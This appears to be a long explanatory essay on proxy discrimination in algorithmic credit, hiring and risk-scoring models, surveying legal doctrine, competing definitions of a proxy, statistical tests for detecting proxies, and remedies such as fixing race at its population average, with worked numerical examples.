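Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts might not follow the bureau's reading of the statute. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, so a mortgage lender could still face a disparate-impact claim for using the same zip code.

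### Neutral features chosen to help

The commentary applies to "advantaging" as well as "disadvantaging", and its wording closely follows the Justice Department's guidance of 29 July 2025 to organisations that receive federal money. *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) quotes the guidance, whose examples of possible unlawful proxies include "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. Universities could use any of these to admit more minority students after *Students for Fair Admissions* stopped them from counting race directly.

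The best-known lawsuit on this point concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the school board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school in its area. Staff, who did not see applicants' names or race, also gave credit for circumstances such as poverty or attending a middle school that had sent few pupils to Jefferson before. Asian American applicants' share of the offers fell from 73% to 54%, and the Coalition for TJ, a group of parents and others, sued.

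The trial judge ruled for the Coalition, finding that the board had changed the rules to alter the school's racial make-up. The federal appeals court reversed in 2023. It compared Asian Americans' share of offers (54%) with their share of applicants (about 49%) and found that the new policy did not disadvantage them. It also held that wanting a more diverse school is different from wanting to exclude Asian Americans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that this reasoning would let a school deliberately reduce a successful group's admissions as long as the group still did better than average.

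Alito has a point about the comparison. If a board wanted fewer Asian American pupils, the drop in their share from 73% would be the effect it wanted, whatever their share of the applicants. But the drop doesn't prove that the board wanted this. Reserving places for every middle school only to spread admissions around the county would have produced much the same figures.

Hellman notes that the law is unsettled on whether choosing a neutral feature to increase diversity is enough to make it a proxy for race. Suppose the lender discovers that zip code produces a racial gap and replaces it with a different feature to narrow the gap. Under *Feeney*, it could lawfully have kept zip code. On a broad reading of the new credit commentary, replacing it might be unlawful, because the lender chose the new feature to help Black applicants. *Ricci* supports allowing the replacement, since it lets an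 employer designing a test consider how to give every race a fair opportunity.

### One zip code, several definitions

Researchers have mostly looked for definitions that don't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose the lender serves a city with two areas, North and South, and has 1,000 past borrowers from each. In North, 800 are white and 200 are Black, and in South the numbers are reversed. The default rate was 6% in North and 9% in South. The lender's data has no race column. Its model learns to give South applicants a worse score.

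Many writers use "proxy" for any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic, a definition that Tschantz (2022) shows is too broad in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of the definitions. The area easily meets this definition, since someone who guessed race from it would be right 80% of the time. But so does a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait, even though a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell disease isn't using it as a substitute for race. A correlation can also be strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta, so under this definition, whether a feature is a proxy would depend on which population an auditor picks.

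Datta and his colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if the feature reveals the characteristic and the characteristic reveals the feature. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the changing room a person uses is a proxy for their sex, because each reveals the other. Their locker number isn't a proxy, even though it reveals their sex, because their sex doesn't reveal which locker they used.

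In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a definition based on why the feature is predictive. If a law barred life insurers from using genetic information, an insurer's model might still use membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership would predict claims only because it indicates who has the gene, not because joining the group makes anyone ill.

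Write $P$ for the permitted feature, $S$ for the protected characteristic and $y$ for the outcome. On Hellman's reading of their definition, $P$ is a proxy if it predicts $y$ but adds nothing once we know $S$:

$$\Pr(y \mid P, S) = \Pr(y \mid S).$$

The lender's city could satisfy this condition or fail it. The table gives default rates for two possible versions of the city.

| | White, North | Black, North | White, South | Black, South | All of North | All of South |
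|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| City B | 6% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In City A, area has no predictive value among people of the same race, so it predicts only as a proxy for race. Race may in turn stand for things the lender did not record, such as family savings. In City B, race has no predictive value among people in the same area, so area is not a proxy for race. Area might matter there because a large employer in South closed, for example. Without a race column, the lender's records look the same in both cities, and so does the model it trains.

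Real cities mostly fall between these two, where the definition's exact wording matters. Hellman objects that the definition doesn't count zip codes as proxies in a typical redlining case, because they also track income and wealth and so would predict repayment even after an analyst accounts for race. But Tschantz quotes a passage in which Prince and Schwarcz require only that the feature's usefulness come "at least in part" from its unequal effect. Under that wording, most zip codes would count as proxies, and so would many other features of people in a society where race and wealth are correlated.

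Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy *causally*, as a feature that lies downstream of the protected characteristic in a causal diagram and that the analyst chooses to label a proxy. The area would qualify if landlords and estate agents steer Black families to South. But Hellman observes that race plausibly affects income too, through discrimination at work and unequal schooling, so income could qualify. The definition can also miss features that seem like clear proxies. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and hires people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both the willingness to gather carts and the low medical costs, but neither causes the other.

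The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson narrows the causal idea to chains that begin with past acts of discrimination. If banks once refused to lend in South because Black families lived there, and that refusal explains whom the model now picks out, then the area is a proxy. Johnson doesn't require any present correlation with race. This account works well for zip codes, but it can't explain why the Facebook group is a proxy, since patients would form the group even in a society that had never mistreated them.

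The strictest definition comes from British law, where the feature must be *inextricably* connected to the forbidden characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Parliament had set that age at 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The council meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held, by three to two, that this was direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

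Reuben Binns, Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Legal Taxonomies of Machine Bias* (2023) that a trained model can discriminate directly in the same way, since the test in *James* doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. This would have serious consequences for a company, because direct discrimination is hard to justify.

The area in our example isn't a proxy in this sense, because one South applicant in five is white and gets the same worse score. A harder case is a hiring model that marks down graduates of a women's college. It harms only women, but most women are unaffected. European law might count such a feature as a proxy. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. American equal-protection law does not treat pregnancy that way.

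### Putting the definitions in order

Tschantz sorts the definitions by breaking them into simpler parts. In the lender's city, those parts are that the area can reveal race, the model uses the area, the model does not use race itself, and scores differ by race. These facts are separate, and all four could be true by coincidence, for example if the racial gap came entirely from an income column.

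Tschantz therefore also considers the causal questions of whether using the area causes the racial gap, whether the lack of a race column causes the model to use the area, and whether the model uses the area because of its link with race. A definition based on correlation requires only that the area can reveal race, while Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires that the link with race be the reason the area is used.

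The more of these facts hold, and the more strongly, the better the word "proxy" fits. But Tschantz finds no combination that is clearly both necessary and sufficient. He doubts that anyone can turn the term into a precise prohibition, because any definition will either be artificially narrow or disallow almost all classification. The two wordings of Prince and Schwarcz's definition support his view. Few zip codes count as proxies under the wording that requires a feature's predictive value to come only from race. The other wording requires only part of that value to come from race, and it's hard to find a feature of people's lives that wouldn't count.

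Hellman thinks it is a mistake to look for the one correct relationship between a proxy and the forbidden feature, because people use "proxy" for several relationships and nothing about the word can settle which is right. The important question is when a court should treat a permitted feature as if it were the forbidden one, and the answer depends on two further disputes.

People disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman gives the example of Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified. Jack has discriminated by race if "because of" refers to what caused his decision, but not if it refers to his own reasons. The view based on reasons implies that a feature is a proxy only when somebody chose it to reach a protected group. The view based on causes also allows the statistical and historical definitions.

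The other dispute is about why the law protects race and sex. Hellman argues that it does so because treating people differently by these traits tends to demean them. By that standard, marking down graduates of a women's college uses a proxy for sex, since it conveys much the same thing as marking down women. A preference for students whose parents did not go to college does not use a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to increase racial diversity. Zip code is a harder case, but the well-known history of redlining gives it some of the meaning of race.

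This account gives sensible results for features that people recognise, but it is harder to apply to features that nobody can see. A model may combine 40 innocent-looking inputs into a good estimate of race. The combination has no name or history, and it expresses nothing to an applicant who will never learn of it. Tschantz describes a related argument by Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitate to condemn a proxy while it stays hidden because it can't reinforce public prejudice. But a hidden proxy still harms the applicants who are refused loans because of it.

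### When nobody chose the proxy

The table applies each definition to the area in the lender's model.

| Definition | Is the area a proxy for race? | Needs a human purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | yes | no |
| Predictive value only from race | in City A, not in City B | no |
| Causal descent | if race affects where people live and the analyst labels it a proxy | no |
| History of discrimination | if past discrimination explains whom it picks out | no |
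| Inextricable connection | no | no |
| Hellman's own view | plausibly | no |
| *Feeney* | if officials chose it because of its racial effect | yes |
| 2026 credit rule | if the lender designed or applied it with that intention | yes |

In American law, the definitions that require a purpose apply in constitutional cases and, for now, in federal credit cases. Hellman says that these definitions leave almost no proxies in machine learning. A training algorithm that selects the feature South does so because it predicts default, not for any purpose concerning Black borrowers. Tschantz mentions research that attributes intentions to algorithms, and Hellman leaves open whether some algorithmic processes are enough like acting for a reason. Courts would have to go well beyond *Feeney* to accept that an algorithm can have a purpose in this sense.

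People still choose which features to offer the algorithm, which target it should predict and which of several trained models to use. They may also learn of a racial gap and decide to leave the model as it is. A racial purpose behind any of these decisions could satisfy *Feeney*, which covers officials who "reaffirmed" a rule as well as those who first adopted it. An investigator would look for that purpose in emails and meeting notes, since the trained model would look the same with or without it.

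When no one chose a feature in order to discriminate, applicants depend on disparate-impact law, which still covers jobs and housing whether a person or an algorithm selected the feature.

Relying on purpose also rewards companies for not testing their models for proxies, because a lender that never tests has nothing in its files to suggest that it wanted one. In the 1990s, Alexander and Cole discussed a school that adopts a policy without knowing that it works through race, and they called placing "a premium on ignorance" an uncomfortable constitutional position.

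Constitutional law might offer one way to challenge a model without proving purpose. Under *Feeney*, a racial classification is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation", and purpose matters only once it is clear that a rule classifies by something else. Suppose a state agency's model works out each applicant's race from their address and other details, then sorts people by the result. A challenger could argue that the agency is classifying by race, even though no official intended this or knew about it. Stevens saw no difference between a covert classification and a purposeful one, but a trained model could classify people covertly without anyone intending it to. Courts have not settled whether to accept this argument. The challenger would need evidence that the model was using race itself, rather than the lost jobs or low savings that go with living in South.

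## Can a statistical test separate a good predictor from a proxy?

A statistical test can separate a good predictor from a proxy only if someone first decides which differences between people may legitimately affect the decision. This applies to the tests that lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed for telling whether a feature is useful in its own right or only stands in for race.

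### How much the output reveals about race

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit. Swisher proposes a legal ceiling on the mutual information between a model's output and any protected characteristic, and illustrates it with a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. If $R$ is race and $M$ is the model's output,

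$$I(R;M) = \sum_{r,m} p(r,m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r,m)}{p(r)\,p(m)}.$$

If race and output were unrelated, a quarter of the applicants would be white and recommended, a quarter Black and recommended, and so on. In fact 40% are white and recommended, 40% are Black and not recommended, and each of the other two combinations has 10%. So

$$I(R;M) = 2\left(0.40 \log_2 \tfrac{0.40}{0.25}\right) + 2\left(0.10 \log_2 \tfrac{0.10}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.278 \text{ bits}.$$

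The scale runs from zero bits, where the output reveals nothing about race, to one bit, where it reveals race exactly. Swisher suggests a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits. A company whose model exceeded the ceiling would have to show that it had a compelling interest in doing so and that no less discriminatory design existed. Swisher expects the model's training data to be enough for the calculation, but many lenders would first have to infer applicants' race.

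A ceiling of 0.1 bits can allow large racial disparities. New Haven's exam for lieutenants failed the four-fifths rule badly, yet knowing whether a candidate passed gives only 0.044 bits of information about whether the candidate was white or Black.

Mutual information also depends on the size of the groups. If only 5% of applicants were Black and the model still recommended 80% of white and 20% of Black applicants, the mutual information would fall from 0.278 to 0.056 bits. Swisher suggests dividing the mutual information by the uncertainty about race that exists before anyone sees the output, and setting the ceiling at 10%. The model with few Black applicants then scores about 20% and exceeds the ceiling. The New Haven exam scores 5% and still passes.

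Wherever the ceiling is, mutual information can't distinguish a model that measures skill from one that doesn't. Suppose 400 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants have the skill the job needs. Model A recommends exactly those 500 people. Model B ignores skill and uses neighbourhood, so it recommends 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, skilled or not.

| Applicants | Model A recommends | Model B recommends |
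|---|---|---|
| 400 skilled white | 400 | 320 |
| 100 unskilled white | 0 | 80 |
| 100 skilled Black | 100 | 20 |
| 400 unskilled Black | 0 | 80 |

Both models recommend 400 white and 100 Black applicants, so both score 0.278 bits. To separate them, an auditor can measure how much the output reveals about race among people with the same skill $S$, and then average over the skilled and unskilled:

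$$I(R;M \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\, I(R;M \mid S=s).$$

Model A recommends every skilled applicant and no unskilled one. Once we know an applicant's skill, the model's output adds no information about race, so it scores zero. Model B recommends 80% of skilled white applicants and 20% of skilled Black applicants, and the same shares of unskilled white and Black applicants. It scores about 0.18 bits.

The employer could defend Model A as job-related, since its racial gap comes entirely from who has the skill. The employer couldn't defend Model B this way, because it treats equally skilled people differently depending on where they live. Under Swisher's rule, the employer would have to justify both. That may be reasonable if the ceiling is used only to select models for closer review. Swisher does not present mutual information as a universal measure of fairness.

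Holding a legitimate factor fixed also exposes the bank that made offers to interested customers in white areas and uninterested ones in Black areas. The bank made offers to half of each racial group, so the plain mutual information between offers and race is zero. But among customers with the same level of interest, whether someone received an offer reveals their race exactly, so the mutual information with interest held fixed is a full bit.

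These results depend on how accurately skill is measured. Suppose 250 people in each group have the skill, but biased supervisors have rated 400 white and 100 Black people as skilled. Model A matches the ratings, so it still scores zero against them, and an auditor who had only the ratings would clear it. If the 400 include all 250 skilled white people and the 100 Black people are all skilled, Model A recommends 150 unskilled white people and passes over 150 skilled Black people. Measured against true skill, it scores 0.40 bits, more than twice Model B's score.

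Sargeant and Magnusson discuss a similar condition for scores. If $x_l$ stands for the legitimate features and $x_p$ for the protected ones, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{p}(y \mid x) \mid x_l, x_p\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{p}(y \mid x) \mid x_l\right],$$

which means that people with the same legitimate features get the same average score whatever their race or sex. They complain that research on fairness often compares predictions without asking how accurate the predictions are. British law often allows distinctions based on true differences between people, so a court would need to know whether a gap reflects such a difference or an error in estimating it.

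### Adding race back in

A court could compare the models available for the same job instead of setting one ceiling for every model. Fagan argues in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* that when two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the law should require the one with less *proxy power*, the extent to which a protected characteristic indirectly explains the outcome.

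For example, a model based on credit scores and another based on details such as the applicant's device and email address might both be 95% accurate. If the first has a proxy power of 0.08 and the second 0.05, the lender should use the second. In another of Fagan's examples, an employer's model recommends 60 men and 40 women if it includes applicants' undergraduate majors, and 50 of each if it doesn't. The projected profit is $20 million either way, so the employer must drop the feature.

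This comparison would count against Model B, which classifies only 680 of the 1,000 applicants correctly. Model A classifies all of them correctly and has the same racial gap. But as Fagan notes, the comparison requires a measurable goal, which Harvard's is not.

Proxy power is also hard to measure. The intuitive method is to combine each feature's correlation with race and its importance to the prediction, then add up the results. Fagan warns that this can give wrong answers, and for some cases suggests a calculation based on *R-squared*, the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains. An analyst regresses repayment on the model's features, then adds race. If R-squared rises from 65% to 70%, race has a proxy power of 5%.

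That calculation can give the lowest score to the worst proxies, because the increase from adding race measures only the predictive value that the other features don't already capture. In City A, where default depends on race alone, area explains 0.3% of the variation in default, and adding race raises this to 0.9%. If every borrower in North were white and every borrower in South were Black, area would be a perfect stand-in for race. Adding race would then explain no more of the variation, so the measured proxy power would be zero.

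The same thing happens in Fagan's example of a bank that uses surname changes and joint accounts as perfect stand-ins for marital status. The two features already explain all the variation in default, so marital status can't explain any more of it. Fagan suggests that regulators might eventually ignore differences between models whose proxy power is below a cap such as 5%. Measured this way, the bank's model would fall below the cap.

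The analyst can learn more from the same pair of regressions by comparing the feature's coefficient in each. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes proxy discrimination as a form of omitted-variable bias, in which a feature absorbs some of the predictive power of a characteristic that the analyst left out. If the feature's coefficient changes when the analyst adds the characteristic, the feature was partly a proxy for it.

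A regression of default on area gives South a coefficient of three percentage points in both versions of the lender's city. Adding race to the regression reduces the coefficient to zero in City A but leaves it at three in City B. The lender can therefore use this test to tell which version is real, but only if it can get data on race.

A draft Colorado insurance regulation treats any change in a feature's coefficient after an analyst adds race to the model as evidence that the feature may contribute to unfair discrimination. This standard is strict because adding race would shift the coefficients of many ordinary features, including income, at least a little.

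### Height and strength

*Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, bases its test on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama had set a minimum height and weight for prison guards, which excluded far more women than men. The state argued that guards needed to be strong. The Supreme Court accepted that strength might be a valid requirement, but ruled against Alabama because the state had not shown how height and weight related to the strength a guard needs, and could have tested strength directly.

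Bartlett and colleagues call their procedure the *input accountability test*. It has three steps.

1. Name a legitimate target, such as strength.
2. Take people whose strength is known, and split their height into a part that strength explains and a remainder $\varepsilon$: $\text{Height}_i = a + \alpha\,\text{Strength}_i + \varepsilon_i$.
3. Check whether the remainder differs by sex: $\varepsilon_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Female}_i$. If $\beta_1$ is not zero, exclude height from the model.

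The table applies this to four invented guards. Strength runs from 0 to 100, and the job requires 60. The regression line is $\text{Height} = 146 + 0.45 \times \text{Strength}$.

| Guard | Strength | Height (cm) | Height predicted from strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 80 | 182 | 182 | 0 |
| Second man | 60 | 178 | 173 | +5 |
| First woman | 60 | 168 | 173 | −5 |
| Second woman | 40 | 164 | 164 | 0 |

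Taller guards are generally stronger, so height does predict strength. But the remainder averages +2.5 for the men and −2.5 for the women, so height fails the test (a real test would need many more people). A minimum height of 170 cm would reject the first woman and accept the second man, although they are equally strong.

A feature can pass the test even if using it leads to errors. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' examples, selecting people by muscle mass wrongly rejects one strong man and one strong woman, and wrongly accepts one weak man and one weak woman. More men than women qualify because more of the men are strong enough, but the errors don't favour either sex.

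Excluding a feature usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. Bartlett and colleagues argue that courts already accept this loss, and cite *Murphy v. Derwinski* (1993). Federal veterans' hospitals required Catholic chaplains to be ordained, which excluded all women. Ordination made it nearly certain that a chaplain could perform every Catholic service, but a federal appeals court held that an endorsement from the Church was enough, because most of the work did not require a priest and hospitals could arrange for one when needed.

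In at least one set of loans, dropping the features that failed the test made the model only slightly worse at prediction. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020), Bartlett and colleagues applied the test to about 307,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe. They treated income, debts, credit scores and similar features as legitimate, and tested 37 others for bias against women. Only three failed, including whether the applicant had given an employer's phone number and a type of marriage, which an American lender couldn't have used anyway. Dropping the three reduced the model's AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7409, a loss of about 12% of what the extra features had added.

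With so many loans, even a trivial difference between men and women is statistically significant. The researchers therefore estimated how often a randomly chosen woman has a higher remainder than a randomly chosen man, and ignored results within one percentage point of 50%. For the type of marriage, the figure was 47.2%. The one-point margin is a judgment, and a court might choose a different one.

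The choice of legitimate features matters more. If credit scores are biased against some group, a feature that has the same bias can pass the test. Bartlett and colleagues recognise this and suggest repeating the test with other measures of the target, as researchers did when they compared health costs with illness.

Random errors in the target cause the opposite mistake. The men in the table have an average strength of 70 and the women 50. If half the variation in the prison's strength records were random error, the regression would give recorded strength too little weight. Even a perfect new test of strength would then leave an average remainder of +5 for men and −5 for women, and the prison would have to discard it.

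This matters for lending because default is a very rough measure of creditworthiness, and most risky borrowers repay. In both versions of the lender's city, about 80% of the Black borrowers who repaid live in South, compared with about 20% of the white borrowers who repaid. So if the target is recorded default, area fails the input accountability test in both cities, while the coefficient test rejects it only in City A. Either result is defensible for City B, because area predicts default equally well for both races there, but a Black borrower who will repay is still much more likely than a white one to get the worse score.

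Even a feature that passes the test can be misused. If the prison measured strength perfectly but required 80 when the job needs only 60, the test would find no bias, yet only the first man among the four guards would qualify. Bartlett and colleagues want courts to check the cut-off separately.

### Searching inside the model

A proxy may also be a combination of features that the model calculates on the way to its output. Datta and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for such combinations in a model written out as a program, such as a decision tree, by examining each intermediate calculation. If $c(x)$ is one of these calculations and $g$ is the rest of the program, the model is $f(x) = g(x, c(x))$. The algorithm computes two numbers for each calculation.

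The first is its association with the protected characteristic $Z$:

$$d(c,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(c \mid Z) + H(Z \mid c)}{H(c,Z)}.$$

Here $H(c \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the calculation once we know the characteristic, $H(Z \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the characteristic once we know the calculation, and $H(c,Z)$ is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

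The second is the calculation's influence, which is the probability that the decision about one person would change if we replaced the result of their calculation with that of someone else, $x'$, chosen at random:

$$\iota = \Pr\left[g(x, c(x)) \neq g(x, c(x'))\right].$$

The algorithm reports every calculation whose association and influence both reach thresholds the auditor set. In the bank that hid its discrimination, checking whether a customer lives in $b_1$ or $b_2$ has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5, so the algorithm would flag it.

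For the bank that lends only in $w_1$ and $b_1$, the equivalent check has an association of 0 with race. The raw zip code has an association of 0.5, because it reveals an applicant's race, but knowing an applicant's race still leaves two possible zip codes. An auditor who set a low threshold and counted the raw zip code as a calculation would flag this harmless bank too.

Datta and colleagues tried the algorithm on three sets of records. The largest, the Adult dataset, describes about 48,000 people and records whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree to predict income, as a bank might do before lending. The tree first split people by family relationship, whose values included "husband" and "wife", so it had a strong proxy for sex.

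Another test used the promotion results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci*. The association between race and the promotion rule as a whole was 0.044. It was slightly higher for the separate parts of the rule, at 0.051 for lieutenants and 0.060 for captains. Every candidate who met the rule for lieutenant was white. The differences between these associations are small and come from few people, so they could be due to chance.

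The third dataset covered 125 credit applicants in Japan and came with an expert's lending rules, one of which was to reject unemployed, unmarried women. After removing sex from the data, the researchers trained a decision tree that first checked whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness had an association of 0.020 with sex, compared with 0.005 for the whole tree. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might justify using joblessness on grounds of business necessity.

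Their algorithm can't make that decision. Their theory assumes a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person who decides whether each flagged calculation is acceptable. For the final recommendation, the algorithm would report the same association with race (0.16) and the same influence (0.5) in Models A and B. To tell the models apart, the person would need to know that Model A measures a skill the job requires.

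Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, built part of that judgment into the search. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results: $\hat{Y} = \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_n X_n$. Any part of this sum can be a proxy, including fractions of its terms:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha_i \leq 1.$$

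The fractions matter because half of one term plus the whole of another may correlate with race more strongly than either term alone. Association is now the squared correlation between $P$ and the protected characteristic, and influence is $\text{Var}(P)/\text{Var}(\hat{Y})$. The algorithm looks for the most influential part whose association reaches the threshold. An exact search can fail, so Yeom and colleagues also offer an approximate one that sometimes flags parts that aren't proxies but never misses a proxy. Their algorithm took less than a second on each of two real datasets.

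A user can exempt one feature whose use is justified, such as prior convictions in a model for the police. The algorithm then excuses a proxy if what remains after removing the exempt feature is no longer a proxy, and if the whole proxy tracks race hardly more closely than the exempt feature alone. Without the second condition, a developer could combine the exempt feature with others to get a better indicator of race. If skill is exempt, an auditor could excuse Model A but still object to Model B.

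The first dataset came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues had no access to the police's model, so they trained a linear model on data from 290,085 people to imitate it. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. No part of the model whose association with race was 0.05 or more had an influence above 0.03 on its output. When they exempted gang membership, the highest association of any remaining proxy was below 0.033. But if the police were quicker to record Black people as gang members, the exemption would excuse that bias.

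The second dataset described 1,994 American communities. The researchers trained a model to predict violent crime rates from 90 features, none of which measured race directly. The strongest association between any single feature and race was 0.73. A combination of 58 features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The input accountability test checks features one at a time, so it would miss the combination's stronger association with race.

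These results need careful interpretation, though. Another combination in the same model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction, because other features cancelled most of it out. An algorithm that can weight 90 related features freely also has a good chance of finding some combination that resembles race. The model adds up all its terms at once and does not need to calculate that combination separately.

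Earlier work on the Adult dataset used mutual information to identify family relationship as a proxy for sex and native country as a proxy for race. Mutual information gives one number for a whole feature, so it can't show which countries stand in for which races. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tests each value separately on the same dataset, and identifies "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. A lender could then merge the two into "spouse" and keep the rest of the feature.

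*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies by logic instead of correlation. An auditor writes down background facts, such as which combinations of features occur only among women, and uses them to explain a single decision. If these facts don't mention the protected characteristic, the method finds no proxies. The paper also proves that wherever a proxy exists, there are two decision procedures that are equivalent given those facts, one of which counts as biased.

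Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have four properties they consider natural. One of these is that a model which uses a perfect stand-in for race should count as using race. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written. A company could hide a proxy by rewriting its program, but they assume that the company cooperates with the auditor.

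Neither search algorithm can handle a language model. Yeom and colleagues' algorithm works only on linear models. Datta and colleagues' algorithm can miss a large number of weak proxies that act together. Their programming language can express a deep neural network, but the resulting program would be too large to search.

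## Does removing a forbidden feature stop a model from using it?

The simplest way to try to keep a model from using race is to leave race out of its data. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight common criminal-justice tools in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) and found that all of them do this. Omitting race guarantees that two people who differ only in race get the same score. But the model can still partly use race, because the remaining features can partly substitute for it in the prediction.

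### How a deleted trait comes back

Suppose a lender gives borrowers points for risk, so a higher score is worse. Let $A$ be 1 for people with a protected trait, who are half of all borrowers. Let $X$ be 1 for people with some permitted feature, such as having moved home in the past year. The feature is present in 80% of people with the trait and 20% of everyone else. In the lender's old loans, risk follows

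$$\text{score} = 10X + 20A.$$

The lender now deletes $A$ and trains the model again. Because the two groups are the same size, 80% of the people with the feature also have the trait, so their average score is $10 + 20 \times 0.8 = 26$. Only 20% of the people without the feature have the trait, so their average is $20 \times 0.2 = 4$. The model sees only $X$ and learns

$$\text{score} = 4 + 22X.$$

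The weight on $X$ has risen from 10 to 22 because $X$ now partly stands in for the missing trait. The extra 12 points equal the trait's own weight times the difference in how common the trait is among people with and without $X$, or $20 \times (0.8 - 0.2)$. This is omitted-variable bias, which analysts look for by adding race to a regression and checking whether the other coefficients change. The bias is zero if the trait doesn't predict the outcome or if no other feature predicts the trait.

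Even in this example, deletion reduces the average gap between the groups from 26 points to 13.2. But a borrower who has the feature without the trait, and whose true score is 10, now gets a score of 26, because most people with the feature also have the trait.

Deletion is harder still when the input is text, such as the anonymised résumés from which language models inferred ethnicity, since there is no column to remove. (Some researchers try instead to remove a concept from a model's internal states.)

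### Putting the trait back in to take it out

Yang and Dobbie recommend a remedy that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed in 2011. It has two steps.

1. Train the model with $A$ included, so that $X$ gets its proper weight of 10.
2. Score every new applicant as if $A$ were the population average, here 0.5, whatever their own value.

Everyone's score is then $10X + 20 \times 0.5 = 10X + 10$. The lender needs to know which past borrowers have the trait, but not which applicants do.

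| Borrower | True score | Trait deleted | Trait fixed at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and feature | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Trait only | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Feature only | 10 | 26 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Average with the trait | 28 | 21.6 | 18 |
| Average without it | 2 | 8.4 | 12 |

A gap of six points remains, because the feature predicts risk even among people of the same group and is more common in one group. Yang and Dobbie accept gaps of this kind. The remedy also raises the typical (root-mean-square) error, from 8 points when the lender deletes the trait to 10 when it fixes the trait at its average.

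The remedy can't correct for bias in how a feature was measured. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that gives arrests their proper statistical weight will still count those extra arrests against them. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and know of no systematic correction. As a partial answer, they offer a second method, which trains the model only on white people and applies the resulting weights to everyone. They reason that biased policing may have distorted white people's records less.

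### A test on New York defendants

Yang and Dobbie tried both methods on 264,379 criminal cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. All the defendants were Black or white men whom judges had released before trial, and the models predicted who would miss a court date. The eleven features included age, the current charge, past convictions and average income in the county of arrest.

All eleven features were correlated with race, so an agency that deleted every correlated feature would have had nothing left to predict with. In a sample this large, though, even a weak correlation is statistically significant, so the finding doesn't mean that each feature reveals much about race.

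The researchers then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race fixed at its average | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Deleting race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and fixing race at its average added only 0.9 more. Those 0.9 points amount to about 1,200 more Black defendants among the roughly 132,000 released in this sample. Yang and Dobbie estimate 3,500 for the whole city, but they seem to have applied the 0.9 points to all defendants instead of the half whom the model would release. There were only two more missed court dates for every 10,000 people released.

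The remedy made little difference because there was little effect to remove. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded features, and deleting race barely changed the other weights. For example, ten more years of age lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points with race included and by 2.8 without it. The features also explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. A lender with thousands of features might find a much larger effect.

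Training only on white defendants changed the weights far more. In the full data, a property charge was associated with a slightly lower risk of missing court than the miscellaneous charges used for comparison, but among white defendants it was associated with a higher risk. Applying the weights learned from white defendants to everyone therefore raises the scores of Black defendants charged with property crimes, although the data suggest that the charge lowers their risk.

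### When deletion favours the protected group

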